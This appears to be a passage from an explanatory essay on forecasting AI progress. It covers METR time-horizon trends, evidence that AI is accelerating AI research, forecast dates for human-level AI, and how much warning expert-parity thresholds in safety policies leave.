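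Forecasters can overcorrect for past misses. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March that looked far too low, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* raised the forecast to over 100 hours. METR has since estimated that GPT-6 Astra, from September, has a time horizon of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, one more doubling by the end of December would give about 80 hours, between the two forecasts. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

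Most published forecasts since 2021 have been too slow, especially those from superforecasters and the public. The main exceptions are from people who expected very fast progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo put actual progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the pace in AI 2027, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. According to Todd, advances that AI company leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. A forecaster would have done well to stay closer to the optimists than to the other groups, but with later dates.

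### Smooth progress or sudden surges?

All of these methods assume that the pace stays the same. One dispute is whether models improve gradually on a given kind of task or go quickly from failing to succeeding.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT FutureTech, found that language models improved gradually at text-based work. Experienced workers rated answers from 41 models to more than 12,000 examples of such work, and an answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

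That is a gain of about 0.35 in log-odds a year. At this pace, models would take almost eight years to go from succeeding at 20% of such tasks to succeeding at 80%. METR's results imply a much faster gain of about 1.5 a year on tasks of a fixed length, because its time horizons doubled every 143 days among 2024 models and its 80% horizons are about a fifth of its 50% horizons. At that pace, going from 20% to 80% would take less than two years.

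Doubling times don't show this difference. Mertens and colleagues find that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figure for the same period. This is because success depends little on task length in their data. A tenfold increase in length reduces the log-odds of success by only 0.27, so a small improvement is enough to cover tasks twice as long. In their reanalysis of METR's data, the decline is four times as steep. At that slope, the same yearly gain would mean a doubling every 11 months. They therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

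Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. METR's tasks are mostly programming with automatic scoring, while the MIT tasks cover most occupations that involve text. As on GDPval, disagreement between raters may also have made progress look slower. The workers judged written answers of up to 700 words to prompts that contained all the necessary information, so the study couldn't measure how much models had improved at using files and software.

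For office work in general, the gradual trend is the better guide. Mertens and colleagues extrapolate it to success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, which they call a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow. But their newest models date from the third quarter of 2025, so we can't tell from their data whether progress has accelerated since.

### Has progress sped up since October 2025?

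METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that period at one company. METR staff spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

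Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Public scores also show little sign that progress has sped up overall. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 15 points a year between August 2025 and September 2026, close to its earlier pace with reasoning models. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with its rivals for part of this period, or the largest gains may be in models that companies haven't released.

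Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, favours the second explanation. Public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but adding internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a single jump hard to defend. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers.

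A one-off jump and a faster pace shorten the wait for a nearby baseline by similar amounts, but a faster pace shortens the wait for a distant one by much more. In the first example, the trend line would reach the 70% baseline in 7.5 months and a 90% baseline in 18. A one-off gain of 0.5 in log-odds would cut those waits to about 3.5 and 14 months, while a doubled pace would cut them to about four and nine. Passing one more baseline early is therefore weak evidence of which change has happened.

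*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

If AI has really doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the argument in three steps:

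- Capability grows through both better algorithms and more computing power. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
- Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of the previous figure.
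- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough figure for today is 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which fits, although people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. The third step also means the acceleration could fade. If AI's help stopped growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, progress would slow towards its old pace.

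An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, gives another reason to expect a slowdown. It attributes much of the progress since 2024 to reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small part of developers' compute. If that share is 1%, a developer can give reinforcement learning fifty times as much compute by raising the share to 50%, without buying more chips. After that, the share can at most double, and further growth depends on the developer's total compute. The essay forecast that time horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027.

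That hadn't happened by November 2026, when METR's new suite showed a doubling time about half as long. The argument that compute limits how long the fast trend can last may still prove right, because it sets no exact end date. For now, the evidence for a faster pace is stronger for Anthropic than for the industry as a whole, and in both cases it applies mainly to tasks with clear answers.

### Dates for human-level AI

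Long-range forecasts add another uncertain step, because forecasters must decide what score or time horizon would correspond to the milestone. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the time horizon an AI would need on METR's tasks to match the best programmers at AI companies. Lifland's 2025 estimate was a time horizon of ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. The two ends are almost 14 doublings apart, which would take more than five years at the 4.5 months per doubling assumed then.

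Revising the required time horizon can move the forecast date as much as new data can. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that companies would value above all their human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes part of this change to lowering the required 80% horizon from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were unsure whether any finite time horizon corresponds to the milestone, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

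METR's assessment then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to bring their forecasts much further forward. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* calculates that AI progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This figure follows from METR's estimates, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The same calculation gives only 1.3 with the all-developer figure of 1.4, so much of their new forecast depends on whether Anthropic's results are typical of the field.

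They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the date a great deal.

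Other forecasts use different levels of human ability. In November, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg. By this he means an AI that can do the range of mental tasks people typically can. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming such AI arrives this century.

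| Forecast | Human level | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Typical person | 65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 90th-percentile professional, every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | Median 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Above top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

Definitions can't explain the whole disagreement, because the hardest milestone in the table has one of the earliest dates. The panel answered before METR's assessment came out, and superforecasters' record on AI suggests the panel's dates are too late, though it doesn't show by how much. Benchmarks also exclude much of the work in those occupations, so a panel that gives weight to the missing parts could reasonably expect a delay of many years after models pass the tests.

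The early dates depend more on whether AI's help with research keeps compounding than on benchmark scores. The forecasters behind them have misjudged the pace in both directions within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found progress well behind AI 2027's forecast, and in November Lifland and colleagues estimated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of it. These findings can both be true because they concern different measures, but together they are a good reason to keep wide intervals around any forecast year.

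### How much warning does expert parity give?

Some safety rules require action when models reach a specified level, such as parity with experts. If the serious danger begins at a higher level, the tier gap determines how much time people have to respond. The time to spare is

tier gap − time to detect the crossing − time to put safeguards in place.

Suppose experts score 70% on the invented test, top performers score 90%, and the danger begins at top-performer level. Models then take 10.7 months to get from expert level to top-performer level. If detecting that a model has reached expert level takes four months and building safeguards takes another six, the safeguards are ready less than a month before the danger begins. If progress doubles in speed, the 10.7 months shrink to 5.4, and the safeguards arrive more than four months late.

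A rule can allow for this by setting the trigger lower. In log-odds, the trigger should be at most

danger level − monthly pace × (months to detect + months to respond).

At the original pace, the trigger score is about 72%, so expert parity is just early enough as a signal to start preparing. At twice the pace, the trigger score drops to 42%. The latest model in the example already scores 47%, so preparation should have started before anyone could have confirmed the faster trend.

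Four months is a realistic time for detecting that AI has sped up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI research itself. According to Cotra, it is met when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. Although METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data, it published the review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July.

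Detection can take longer when it depends on human baselines. Mercor's accountant baseline, for example, came out a year and a half too late. Release dates also leave out part of the delay, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated this gap at 1.2 months in 2025, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months.

Measurement error matters most close to a threshold. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

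METR's later estimate of 1.9 has the same problem. Its 95% interval implies roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. A rule that requires action once the best estimate reaches 2 would not yet apply, but a rule that requires action at a 25% chance that the figure is that high would. The second rule would cause more false alarms, each of which could lead a developer to delay a model that was safe to release.
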